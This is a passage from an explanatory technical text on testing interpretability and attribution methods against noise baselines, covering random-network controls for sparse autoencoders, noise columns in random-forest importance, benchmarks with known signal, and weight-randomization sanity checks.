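| Step 0 | Original random weights, before training | Original random embeddings |
| Re-randomized, all | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Gaussian noise, matched in the same way |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | As above | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | Fresh Gaussian noise at every occurrence of a token |

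The control depends on drawing new noise each time a token occurs. If each token instead kept one random vector, the embedding of "vegetables" would be meaningless but identical in every passage, so a unit could still respond specifically to the word. This happens when all the weights are random. In layer 24 of such a network, the autoencoder found a unit for "vegetables" whose description scored 0.96. With fresh noise, the embeddings of two occurrences of "vegetables" have no more in common than those of "vegetables" and "Tuesday". The language model that writes the descriptions is still given the original passages, but the activations no longer depend on the words in them.

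In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the noise control scored close to chance, while the curves for the trained model and the three randomized versions overlapped. Details were published for sixteen randomly sampled units per version, two from each of eight layers, and the table shows their average scores.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 | All sixteen units |
|---|---|---|---|
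| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Re-randomized, all | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

With eight units in each half, differences of a few hundredths are too small to be meaningful. The gap between the noise control and everything else is more than 0.3, which is too large to be explained by sampling variation.

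Scores tended to rise with model size, except in the noise control. Randomized networks scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, and the gap between them and the trained model narrowed as the models grew. Scores fell from the early layers to the late ones in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but not in the model with 1 billion.

The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of randomized networks about as well as those of the trained model, and usually did far worse on the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that Gaussian vectors are the hardest to reconstruct because a Gaussian has the least structure of any distribution with a given mean and variance.

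They also checked whether the result depended on how they had built the autoencoders. It stayed qualitatively the same when they used ten times as much training data on two model sizes and when they varied the number of units on a third. In the 1-billion model, an autoencoder with only two units per entry of $x$, and four active at a time, was clearly worse at reconstruction but got similar auto-interpretability scores. Scores did fall sharply in the later layers when they severely undertrained the autoencoder, using 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion.

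### A floor can be too low for the claim

In the sample, units from the trained model scored 0.85 and the noise control set a floor of 0.49, but units from networks that had learned nothing scored between 0.84 and 0.87. If the team had tested only the trained model and the noise control, they would naturally have concluded that the autoencoder had found concepts the model learned.

The noise control removes everything the text contributes, including the fact that a word is the same each time it occurs. A score above that floor shows that the units respond to the text in a way a description can capture. It can't show that training is responsible, because the text and the noise both pass through the trained weights. A claim about learning needs a floor from a network without learned weights, and the advantage of 0.36 disappears when measured against that floor.

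The same thing can happen with attributions. Suppose a method scores a hit in the pointing game on 70% of photographs and 20% of images of pure static. If it still scores 65% on photographs after the network's weights are randomized, most of its advantage over static comes from the photographs, perhaps from their outlines or from objects near the centre. Beating the 20% floor therefore shows that the score depends on image content, but it doesn't show that the method reveals what the network learned.

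Descriptions of units in random networks can score highly and still be correct. In layer 16 of a network with trained embeddings and random layers, one unit was active almost exclusively on the word "record". Its description correctly named that word and scored 0.97. Heap and colleagues concede that a random network performs a basic kind of computation on its input, and that an autoencoder may interpret this computation faithfully. The random networks therefore set a floor for judging whether units reflect learning, but not for judging whether their descriptions are right.

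Some of the scores look undeserved. Another unit, from a network with all its weights randomized, got the description "polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.95. In all five passages printed with it, the highlighted letters are "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". The description may have come from other passages, but the example is a reason to read descriptions alongside their scores.

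### Why random networks have units that are easy to describe

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. Text may already be in superposition when it enters the network, and random layers may preserve this. Alternatively, random layers may amplify superposition or even create it.

Their toy model makes the first hypothesis plausible. Let $z$ be a list of features of which only a few are large at once. A matrix $D$ squeezes them into a shorter vector, with a little noise $\varepsilon$:

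$$x = Dz + \varepsilon.$$

Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon.$$

The result has the same form as before, with $WD$ in place of $D$. The features lie along different directions, but they are the same features and just as sparse, whether $W$ is trained or random.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which the team tested experimentally. They generated vectors of 256 entries from 512 features, with about five features active at a time, and compared them with Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and standard deviation. Before the vectors passed through a random two-layer network, autoencoders could represent those built from features much more sparsely than the Gaussian ones at the same reconstruction quality. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, because the network's output was fairly sparse regardless of the input. In a repeat of the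 experiment with GloVe vectors, which are older word embeddings, both the word vectors and the Gaussian ones became easier to represent sparsely after the random network. This supports the second hypothesis, although the test on word vectors used a single random seed. The team leaves open which effect dominates in language models.

Amplification alone cannot explain the auto-interpretability scores. If a network made pure noise look sparse, its units would still be unrelated to the passages, and their descriptions would score at chance. A high score requires each token to have a consistent embedding that can still be identified in the later layers. This requirement fits the first hypothesis better.

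It also suggests what to look for in a random network, namely units that respond to one token. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages behind each description and added up the unit's activation on each distinct token. If token $t$ receives a share $p_t$ of the total, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

which is zero when all the activation falls on a single token and grows as it spreads over more. Among the sixteen published units per version, the trained model's average entropy rises from 0.14 in layers 0–12 to 0.52 in layers 16–28. In the later layers of the three randomized versions, the averages are between 0.07 and 0.09. Training therefore seems to produce units that respond to several related words, while the units of a random network remain tied to one or a few tokens.

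Entropy alone would be a poor measure of quality, because the noise control also averages 0.52 in the later layers. Its units are active on many tokens for reasons unrelated to the text. The trained model differs in combining high entropy with good descriptions. One of its units in layer 16 responds to words connected with death and mourning, with an entropy of 0.54 and a score of 0.87. Six of the sixteen trained units have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.75, and none of the other 64 units do. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but the groups are well separated: no unit from a randomized network has an entropy above 0.37, and no unit from the noise control scores above 0.57. The team regards entropy as a proof of concept, not a direct measure of how abstract a unit is.

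### Evaluations that do separate trained from random networks

Auto-interpretability scores for trained and random transformers do not always overlap. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that the scores clearly distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, which agrees with Heap and colleagues' own results for the smallest Pythia models. They also cite work on chess models, where autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in a trained network than in a random one. Their explanation is that a concept in language often coincides with a rare word, so even a random network passes it along. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, is a useful concept in chess, but it need not be rare and no single input token stands for it.

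Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared trained and random networks on a wider set of measures. They trained autoencoders with about 16,000 units on layer 10 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using its weights from before and after training. Auto-interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. The scores came from a task related to fuzzing, in which a language model predicts which whole passages activate a unit.

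Most of the supervised measures, which use human-labelled text, favoured the trained model by a wide margin. One, sparse probing, tests whether a few units are enough to detect a concept such as a person's profession. Another starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so that it confuses profession with gender. The evaluator sets the units most associated with gender to zero and measures how much the classifier's accuracy on profession recovers. On these two tests, the autoencoders from the random network did about as badly as reading the activations directly, or worse.

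The result reversed on one test, targeted probe perturbation, where autoencoders from the random network scored higher. This test removes the units associated with one class, such as dentists, and checks that a classifier for dentists gets worse while classifiers for other professions do not. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, because the test measures changes in accuracy and classifiers on a random network start from a lower accuracy. They acknowledge that the same objection applies to the test with professors and nurses, although that result favours the trained model.

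Sparse probing has a related difficulty. A classifier that used the full activation vector reached 94% accuracy with the trained network and 84% with the random one, so some of the trained network's advantage in sparse probing may come from its activations rather than from how well the autoencoder divides them into units. The 84% accuracy also shows that a random network preserves much of the information about a text.

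### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Randomizing the language model tests whether the units depend on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests a different claim, that training the autoencoder finds the right units in a trained model. It keeps the trained model and the real text but randomizes a component of the autoencoder. This comparison is stricter because the random component can benefit from everything the model learned and whatever the rest of the autoencoder learns.

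They built three restricted autoencoders. In the first, the decoder's directions are random and never change. In the second, which they call soft-frozen, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder is random and frozen, so chance largely determines which contexts activate a unit, and training can adjust only the unit's threshold and the decoder.

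The restricted autoencoders appear to perform about as well as the fully trained ones on the headline results. They scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 with full training, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with a single unit, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. In the editing test, an evaluator copies the values of selected units from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that its people speak French.

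No single restricted autoencoder achieved all three figures. The next table gives the results for one common autoencoder design, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoder has 73,728 units, of which about 160 are active at a time. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
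|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came closest in probing but did badly in editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across layers, models and designs, with three training runs for each. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The restricted autoencoders can fairly be called competitive with fully trained ones, but not equal to them.

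The small gap in probing is still informative when compared with a baseline that uses no autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 on the same layer of the same model by probing single entries of the activation vector. Full training therefore improves on this baseline by about 0.07, and a decoder made of random directions achieves more than half of that improvement. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their autoencoders separately.

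The interpretability result is weaker than it looks because the score depends on when a unit is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen version scored close to full training, but its encoder could still learn. Freezing the encoder is the more direct test, and in that version only about 30% of units scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction $v$ at the limit of the constraint has the form

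$$v = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,w,$$

where $u$ is the random starting direction and $w$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose $w$, so $v$ can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a learned concept. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, which is the size of these activations, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any unit being able to match a given concept exactly is below $10^{-315}$, but this does not exclude a similarity of 0.6. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3, editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. These declines are modest, so the limited room for learning does not account for most of the scores.

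Korznikov and colleagues had a second reason to distrust the usual measures. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An evaluator who saw only the reconstruction would not have known that most of the features were missing. The researchers present all this as a criticism of how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, not as a verdict against the method.

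### Choosing the noise

"Noise input" can mean several things for a language model, and each leaves different properties of real text in place.

| Noise input | What remains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Independent standard Gaussian vectors | Length of the passage, position of each token | Words, their order, the scale of the embeddings, correlations between their entries |
| Gaussian vectors with matched mean and variance | Also the average and spread of real embeddings | Words, their order, correlations between entries |
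| Real embeddings, drawn afresh for each position | Also the exact vectors that the model knows | The link between the displayed word and its vector, word order |
| The real words of a passage in shuffled order | Which words occur, how often, and their embeddings | Grammar and context |

Heap and colleagues used the first kind in their language models and the second in their toy experiments. A standard Gaussian has a variance of 1 regardless of the scale of the model's embeddings, so their noise control changes the size of the input as well as its content. This probably matters little for the auto-interpretability score, since any fresh noise breaks the link with the words and should lower the score to about 0.5. It could matter more for reconstruction, because vectors of an unfamiliar size may be harder to represent regardless of their meaning.

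For both published units from layer 28 of the noise control, all five example passages begin with the marker that separates documents. The units may be responding to a token's position near the start of the text, which independent Gaussian noise does not remove. Their descriptions instead mention punctuation and function words, and score 0.51 and 0.44.

Shuffling the words produces a different floor. A unit that responds only to "record" would respond to it in any word order, so a description of that unit should keep its high score as long as the language model that judges the description is given the shuffled passage. Shuffled text therefore can't test whether units respond to words at all, but it is suited to testing the stronger claim that they respond to context, because a score then has to exceed what single words can produce.

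The choice of distribution also matters when the noise goes into the weights. Korznikov and colleagues tried random directions drawn uniformly and random directions with the same correlations as real activations. For the frozen decoder in the table above, matching the correlations raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57. For the frozen encoder, it lowered explained variance from 0.48 to 0.11 and the editing score from 0.64 to 0.40. They therefore used the noise that worked better for each component, so that full training was compared with the higher floor.

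## Training data in which some or all features are noise

A model's training data can also contain columns of noise. A high score for such a column may come from a fault in the explanation method, or it may be correct because the model learned to use the noise, as in the hospital example.

### When nothing predicts the outcome

The clearest early evidence comes from random forests. A decision tree predicts an outcome by repeatedly splitting the rows of a table, using a question about one column for each split, such as whether a patient is over 50. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the rows and combines their predictions. Geneticists use forests to pick relevant columns out of large tables, so they need to rank columns by importance. An importance score describes a column's role in the whole forest, and an attribution score describes its role in one prediction. Both are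 easier to interpret if we know what score an irrelevant column would get.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated tables in which no column had any relation to the outcome. Each table had 120 rows, a coin toss for the outcome and five columns. One column was continuous, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and compared three measures:

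- Selection frequency counts how often the trees split on a column.
- Gini importance adds up how much those splits improve the separation of the outcomes.
- Permutation importance is the fall in the forest's accuracy after someone shuffles the column.

Selection frequency favoured columns with more categories, although all five columns should have scored equally. Gini importance was even more strongly biased towards the continuous column and those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged about zero for every column, but its spread across the simulations grew with the number of categories, so the 20-category column could easily look important by chance in a single dataset.

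Part of the cause is that some columns can be split in more ways than others. A column with $k$ unordered categories allows $2^{k-1}-1$ splits. A standard tree tries every possible split and keeps the best, so a column with more splits has more chances to match the outcome by accident. This is the same multiple-testing problem as in the dead salmon study, but within a single tree.

| Column | Possible splits |
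|---|---|
| 2 categories | 1 |
| 4 categories | 7 |
| Continuous, 120 different values | 119 |
| 10 categories | 511 |
| 20 categories | 524,287 |

The other cause is how forests sample rows. They usually draw them with replacement, so each tree's sample repeats some rows and omits others. If the three patients in a rare category all happen to be ill, a sample that contains each of them twice makes the category look more strongly related to illness. Strobl and colleagues demonstrated this with chi-squared tests, which check whether two columns are related. On the original noise, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. After resampling with replacement, they shifted towards zero, most for columns with many categories. A larger dataset does not help, because the resample grows too.

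The remedy addresses both causes. Each tree chooses its next column with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories, and the forest draws 63.2% of the rows without replacement. With both changes, selection frequency and permutation importance were similar across the five noise columns, but changing the trees alone did not achieve this.

They then made the two-category column informative and counted how often it had the highest permutation importance.

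| Chance of a positive outcome in the two categories | Standard forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

Picking one of the five columns at random would find the informative one 20% of the time. With the weakest signal, the standard forest did no better than that, although the corrected forest could often find the informative column.

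Noise columns can also be correlated with each other. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) simulated twelve continuous columns, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another, using 2,000 rows and 500 repetitions. When no column affected the outcome, the trees split more often on the uncorrelated columns, but permutation importance was nearly unbiased, with an inflation of only about 0.014 for the correlated ones. A scaled version, which takes the variability of the importance into account, was substantially biased. They concluded that analysts should compare the importance they observe with values from simulated data in which nothing predicts the outcome.

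### Noise columns as a threshold

An analyst can build this comparison into the real dataset by adding random columns, training the model, and keeping only the real columns that rank above all the random ones. How well this works depends on how many random columns there are. Suppose an irrelevant real column is exchangeable with $m$ noise features, meaning that swapping any of them would leave the probability of every ranking unchanged. Each of the $m+1$ columns is then equally likely to rank highest, so the irrelevant column outranks all the noise with probability

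$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

With 19 noise features this is 5%. If the dataset has 50 irrelevant columns, about 2.5 of them will pass by luck.

The number of false passes varies widely around its average because all 50 columns are compared with the same 19 noise features. If the noise features happen to rank low, many irrelevant columns pass together. When all 69 columns are exchangeable, the chance that none of the 50 passes is 19/69, or 28%, and the chance that five or more pass is 19%. If each column were compared with its own separate set of noise features, these figures would be 8% and 10%. A 95% chance of no false passes would require 950 noise features, since 950/(950 + 50) = 0.95. Adding that many random columns would also change the model being studied, because it would have far more noise to memorize.

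Exchangeability is a strong assumption. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, a continuous noise column and a two-category noise column got different importance scores, though both were irrelevant. A threshold based on continuous noise would therefore be too high for some real columns and too low for others. The Boruta algorithm, a feature-selection method built on random forests, makes its noise by shuffling a copy of every real column. Each copy keeps the original's values and their frequencies but loses its relation to the outcome. Boruta compares each real column with the best of the shuffled copies and repeats the comparison with fresh shuffles, so a single chance result matters less.

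Permutation p-values compare each column's real importance with the same column's importance when the outcomes are shuffled. The analyst shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model, records the column's importance, and repeats this many times. If 3 of 99 shuffled runs give a column at least its real importance, the p-value is (3+1)/(99+1) = 0.04. Shuffling the outcomes keeps the correlations between columns, which shuffling each column separately would destroy, but 99 runs mean training the model 99 more times.

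In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) ran deletion tests on tabular data, replacing columns in order of attribution and recording the model's performance. They added four columns of standard normal noise to each dataset and used the rank of the highest-scoring noise column as a threshold. Columns past that threshold score no better than noise, so the change in performance when they are replaced reveals little about the explanation. The paper also used two other guardrails: the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels, as a lower limit, and a deletion curve for a random order of columns.

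Hameed and colleagues ran 1,350 experiments with five datasets and three attribution methods. The guardrails were most useful for exposing bad replacement values. When the researchers replaced a value with the one furthest from it, performance often fell below that of the model trained on shuffled labels before the test had reached the noise threshold. For explanations of individual predictions, the area of this violation averaged 0.024, compared with 0.007 when they used the column's median and 0.008 when they used a random value from the same column. The curve fell steeply because the altered rows were so unlike the training data, but without the guardrails, someone could have mistaken the steep fall for a sign of an excellent explanation.

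The choice of reference input also affected the results. The average area between a method's deletion curve and the random-order curve was 0.229 when the reference inputs were rows with the opposite label, but only 0.037 when they were the five rows most similar to the one being explained. On a dataset of spam emails, the better reference inputs also pushed the noise columns further down the ranking.

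However, four noise features set a lenient threshold, since an irrelevant column exchangeable with them has a 20% chance of passing. If 400 of the 561 columns in one of the datasets were irrelevant, about 80 would pass. Hameed and colleagues list a more rigorous lower limit as future work.

They also found that the way a column is encoded can distort the comparison. A network usually receives a column with six categories as six columns of zeros and ones. If the original column should have an attribution of 0.12, spread evenly over the six, each gets 0.02, and a noise column with a score of 0.05 outranks all of them. Adding the six attributions together before ranking avoids this, and it moved the noise threshold further down the ranking in their experiments.

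### Datasets with known signal

An experimenter who also generates the outcome knows which columns matter. *ChaosMining* (2024) describes a benchmark built this way. Its tabular part has 15 formulas, each calculating an outcome from one to ten columns. By default, the experimenters added 100 columns of noise, generated 10,000 rows and trained a small network. For a formula with k columns, they then took the k top-scoring columns and measured what share of them were in the formula. Choosing columns at random would give between 1% and 9%, depending on the formula.

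They compared the gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLift (a method that passes contributions backwards through the network) and feature ablation, which sets one column at a time to zero. The plain gradient was consistently best at finding the right columns. However, integrated gradients gave attribution scores closest to the exact values calculated from the formula, followed by feature ablation and then the gradient.

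A likely reason is that the test scores methods on identifying which columns appear in the formula, not on measuring how much each contributed to one output. Suppose a trained network computes $F(x) = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, where only $x_1$ belongs to the true formula and the small weight on $x_2$ is left over from training. For the input (0.01, 0.9), the gradient is (2, 0.1), which ranks the columns correctly. Integrated gradients with a reference input of zero gives (0.02, 0.09), which ranks the noise column first. Those scores are still correct, because $x_2$ contributed more to this output. The result therefore supports using gradients to select features but doesn't show that they explain outputs more accurately.

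Every attribution method did better when the network predicted better. Networks with wider layers were less accurate, and *ChaosMining* suggests that the additional units may have memorized noise. In the image part of the benchmark, the experimenters placed small pictures of objects on backgrounds of either random static or flowers. Both the networks and the attribution methods performed better with the flowers, so static is not necessarily the easiest noise for a network to ignore.

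Zhou and colleagues instead started from real data, the bird photographs described earlier, then reassigned the labels and added a mark. In general, for two classes, they keep each example's label with probability $r$ and otherwise switch it, so a classifier that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. The bird experiment used $r = 0.5$, which makes this limit 50%. Of 100 networks trained on such data, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. A classifier that ignored the mark would have a probability below $10^{-43}$ of doing this on 200 test photographs, so these networks must have used the mark.

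Switching the labels is essential. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Its creators had expected attributions to highlight the background, but a network could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could say which a correct explanation should highlight.

They also corrected a mistake about where the signal is. Suppose one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has one along the bottom. A network can recognize the second class by the missing watermark at the top. An attribution that highlights the empty top edge is then correct, although an evaluator who looks only for the visible watermark would mark it wrong. The region counted as informative must therefore include every place where either class could have a watermark.

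### A nonsense sentence in a prompt

Adding noise columns to a language model's training data would be impractical. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the noise into the prompt of a trained model. Its method, FeatureSHAP, divides a prompt into meaningful parts, such as separate requirements for a program, and estimates a Shapley value for each part by removing combinations of parts and measuring how similar the new output is to the original.

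In a test of FeatureSHAP, researchers inserted a nonsense sentence into the model's input, for example about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and kept only the cases in which the output stayed exactly the same. They tested four language models on writing and summarizing code. The Noise Score is the inserted sentence's share of the total attribution. FeatureSHAP's average Noise Scores were between 0.010 and 0.049, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random attributions scaled to add up to 1.

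The averages are more informative than the medians, which were zero for FeatureSHAP in all eight combinations of model and task. A method that gave the entire attribution to one randomly chosen part of a six-part prompt would also have a median of zero, because that part would be the noise only one time in six. Its average would be 0.17, about the same as for random attributions.

In a harder version, the noise was a sentence from another prompt in the same collection, such as a request for binary search in a task about text. FeatureSHAP's average Noise Score was between 0.009 and 0.035. Vitale and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5-mini, assign attributions after reading the prompt and the output. Its average was between 0.014 and 0.031, and was lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of the eight combinations. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of the eight on a test that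 compares the scores case by case. GPT-5-mini never ran the model it was explaining and could get a low Noise Score by identifying which sentence was out of place, so a low score is weak evidence that an explanation describes the model.

The filter also makes the test easier. In the nonsense version, it kept between 127 and 395 of 1,140 code-writing tasks, depending on the model. In those tasks, the full prompt determined the output so firmly that an added sentence made no difference.

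Even in these cases, the correct Shapley value need not be zero. Suppose a prompt consists of a task and a nonsense sentence. The output's similarity to the original is 1 whenever the task is present, 0.2 with only the nonsense sentence, because the model writes some generic code, and 0 with an empty prompt. Adding the nonsense sentence first raises the similarity by 0.2, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.1. The filter guarantees only that the sentence has no effect on the complete prompt, while a Shapley value also includes its effect on incomplete ones.

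### When a noise feature deserves credit

A noise column in the training data can also warrant a nonzero score simply because the model has learned to use it. Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression to predict the outcomes of 120 patients from 60 columns of random numbers. On average, the regression will account for 60/119, or about half, of the variation in those outcomes. It will be useless for new patients, but its predictions are still weighted sums of the noise columns, so an attribution method that gave all 60 a score of zero would describe the model incorrectly.

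Much of the bias that Strobl and colleagues found came from the training algorithm, so a different explanation method would not have repaired the forest. Selection frequency and Gini importance correctly showed that the standard forest relied heavily on the columns with many categories, and this reliance hurt its predictions. With the strongest signal, the standard forest misclassified 40% of new cases and the corrected forest 34%. The lowest possible error rate was 30%.

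A model may also rely on noise more for some inputs than for others. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) sorted predictions by epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having too little relevant training data. For a random forest, they measured it by how much the trees disagree. They report that explanations focus on signal features for low-uncertainty predictions, but do so less reliably for high-uncertainty ones.

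This can be measured as signal mass, which is the precision score from *AttributionLab* with every real feature marked as one that matters. If a table has 11 real columns and 11 noise columns, attributions of equal size would give a signal mass of 0.5, so a value of 0.6 would be only slightly better than chance. A low value can occur because the method misplaced the attribution or because the model used noise, and signal mass can't distinguish between the two.

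Mikriukov and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring features with their median values. Predictions with low uncertainty changed much more than uncertain ones, and the researchers concluded that the explanations of the low-uncertainty predictions were more faithful. But an undecided prediction cannot fall as far when its main features are replaced. Small attribution scores can match small changes perfectly, so a small change alone cannot show that the explanations of uncertain predictions were wrong.

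Suppressor variables, such as the second instrument in the blood-pressure example, deserve credit even in a perfect model. Let the true pressure $s$ and the monitor's error $d$ be independent with a variance of 1, and let

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = s.$$

The model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts $y$ perfectly, although $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $y$. The feature $x_2$ is still important by any measure based on the model's behaviour. The best linear model using $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. Shuffling $x_2$ without changing the original model raises its error from 0 to 2.

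Generated noise can still serve as a threshold. A column from a random number generator is independent of the outcome and of every other column, so it can't cancel an error in any of them, and the best model ignores it. A real column that looks like noise may cancel such an error. If $x_2$ ranks above all the generated noise, the analyst can therefore conclude that the model uses it, but not that it is related to the outcome.

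### Truth to the model and truth to the data

These cases arise because an explanation can aim to be true to the model or true to the data. Scores that are true to the model describe how it produces its output, while scores that are true to the data identify columns related to the outcome. The two aims call for different scores on a suppressor, which the model uses even though it is unrelated to the outcome on its own, and on a proxy, which is related to the outcome but not used by the model.

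Nicodemus and colleagues studied a proxy in a version of their simulation that did contain signal. The outcome depended on three of the four correlated columns, with coefficients of 5, 5 and 2. The fourth, $x_4$, had a coefficient of zero. Since every column has a variance of 1, the covariance of $x_4$ with the outcome is

$$0.9 \times (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8.$$

This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78, although $x_4$ has no effect of its own. A linear regression on all twelve columns correctly gave $x_4$ a coefficient of about zero, while a regression on $x_4$ alone gave it 10.8. The forests' permutation importance fell between these two results.

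| Column | Related to the outcome by itself | Used by the best model |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = s + d$ | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressor, $x_2 = d$ | No | Yes |
| Proxy, $x_4$ in the simulation by Nicodemus and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Generated noise | No | No |

The right answer depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses a suppressor needs an attribution that is true to the model, because changing that column would change an applicant's result. A biologist looking for genes connected with a disease could waste years on a suppressor, so being true to the data matters more. Proxies are harder to judge. Nicodemus and colleagues point out that in a genome-wide scan, a high score for a marker near the responsible gene helps to locate that gene. In a small study that aims to separate true influences from their neighbours, the same score would mislead.

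No single correction satisfies everyone. For a linear model, the analyst can report each column's covariance with the model's output instead of the column's weight. For $x_1 - x_2$, the covariances are 1 and 0, so the suppressor $x_2$ gets a score of zero. But the same calculation gives the proxy $x_4$ a score of 10.8, even when its weight in the model is zero.

Benchmarks with noise features often score attributions against the process that generated the data rather than against the trained model, without saying so. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes a dataset with 20 columns, of which 15 are pure noise. The benchmark calculates the correct attributions from the coefficients that generated the labels, so the noise columns should get exactly zero. However, the methods explain a neural network that was trained and tested on separate parts of a 5,000-row sample, with a test accuracy of 92.1%. If the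 network gives a noise column a little weight, a method that reports this faithfully scores lower. Zhou and colleagues make the distinction explicit with the example of a white border added to randomly chosen photographs. A network's prediction may depend on the border, but a method meant to find the features that help performance should not highlight it.

When a noise column gets a high attribution score, an experimenter can often find out whether the attribution method or the model is at fault by shuffling the column in new rows and running the trained model again. Generated noise is independent of the other columns, so the shuffled rows are no more unusual than the originals. If the outputs stay the same, the model ignores the column on such data, and the high score points to a fault in the method or its reference input. If the outputs change, the score may be correct, and the model needs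 repair.

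## Randomized weights and shuffled labels

An experimenter can also keep the inputs fixed and change the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues built two tests of attribution methods on the principle that an explanation unaffected by a change in the model cannot explain that change. For example, if a network loses everything it learned about sheep but its map for "sheep" looks the same as before, the map contained none of that knowledge. Both tests compare two maps of the same image, and a method does well when their similarity is low.

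### Destroying the weights

The weight test starts from a trained network and proceeds in stages:

1. Compute the attribution map for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure the similarity of each new map to the original one.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. The network's predictions become meaningless at the first stage, although its lower layers can still detect edges and textures. They also tested independent randomization, in which they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, to show how much each layer matters by itself.

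For photographs, they randomized Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They also used two small networks on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. One was convolutional and classified digits with 99.2% accuracy. The other connected every unit in a layer to every unit in the next and reached 98.7%. They drew the random weights from a narrow bell curve, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

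Besides the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, they tested four methods that are common for images:

- SmoothGrad adds noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps.
- Guided backpropagation is a gradient calculation that discards negative values on the way back from the output to the pixels.
- GradCAM works with the last convolutional layer, whose units form a stack of coarse maps. It weights each map by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that map, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part.
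- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

They measured similarity in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. One uses the signed attribution scores, and the other uses their absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel pushed the output up or down. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two maps. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in them.

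A similarity of 0.3, like a quality score of 0.7, is hard to interpret without a baseline, so they also measured the similarity scores that random maps produce. Using 50 ImageNet images, they compared real gradient maps with random maps, and random maps with each other. All but one of the averages were within 0.005 of zero. The exception was an average edge similarity of 0.078 between two maps of uniform noise.

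### Which maps changed

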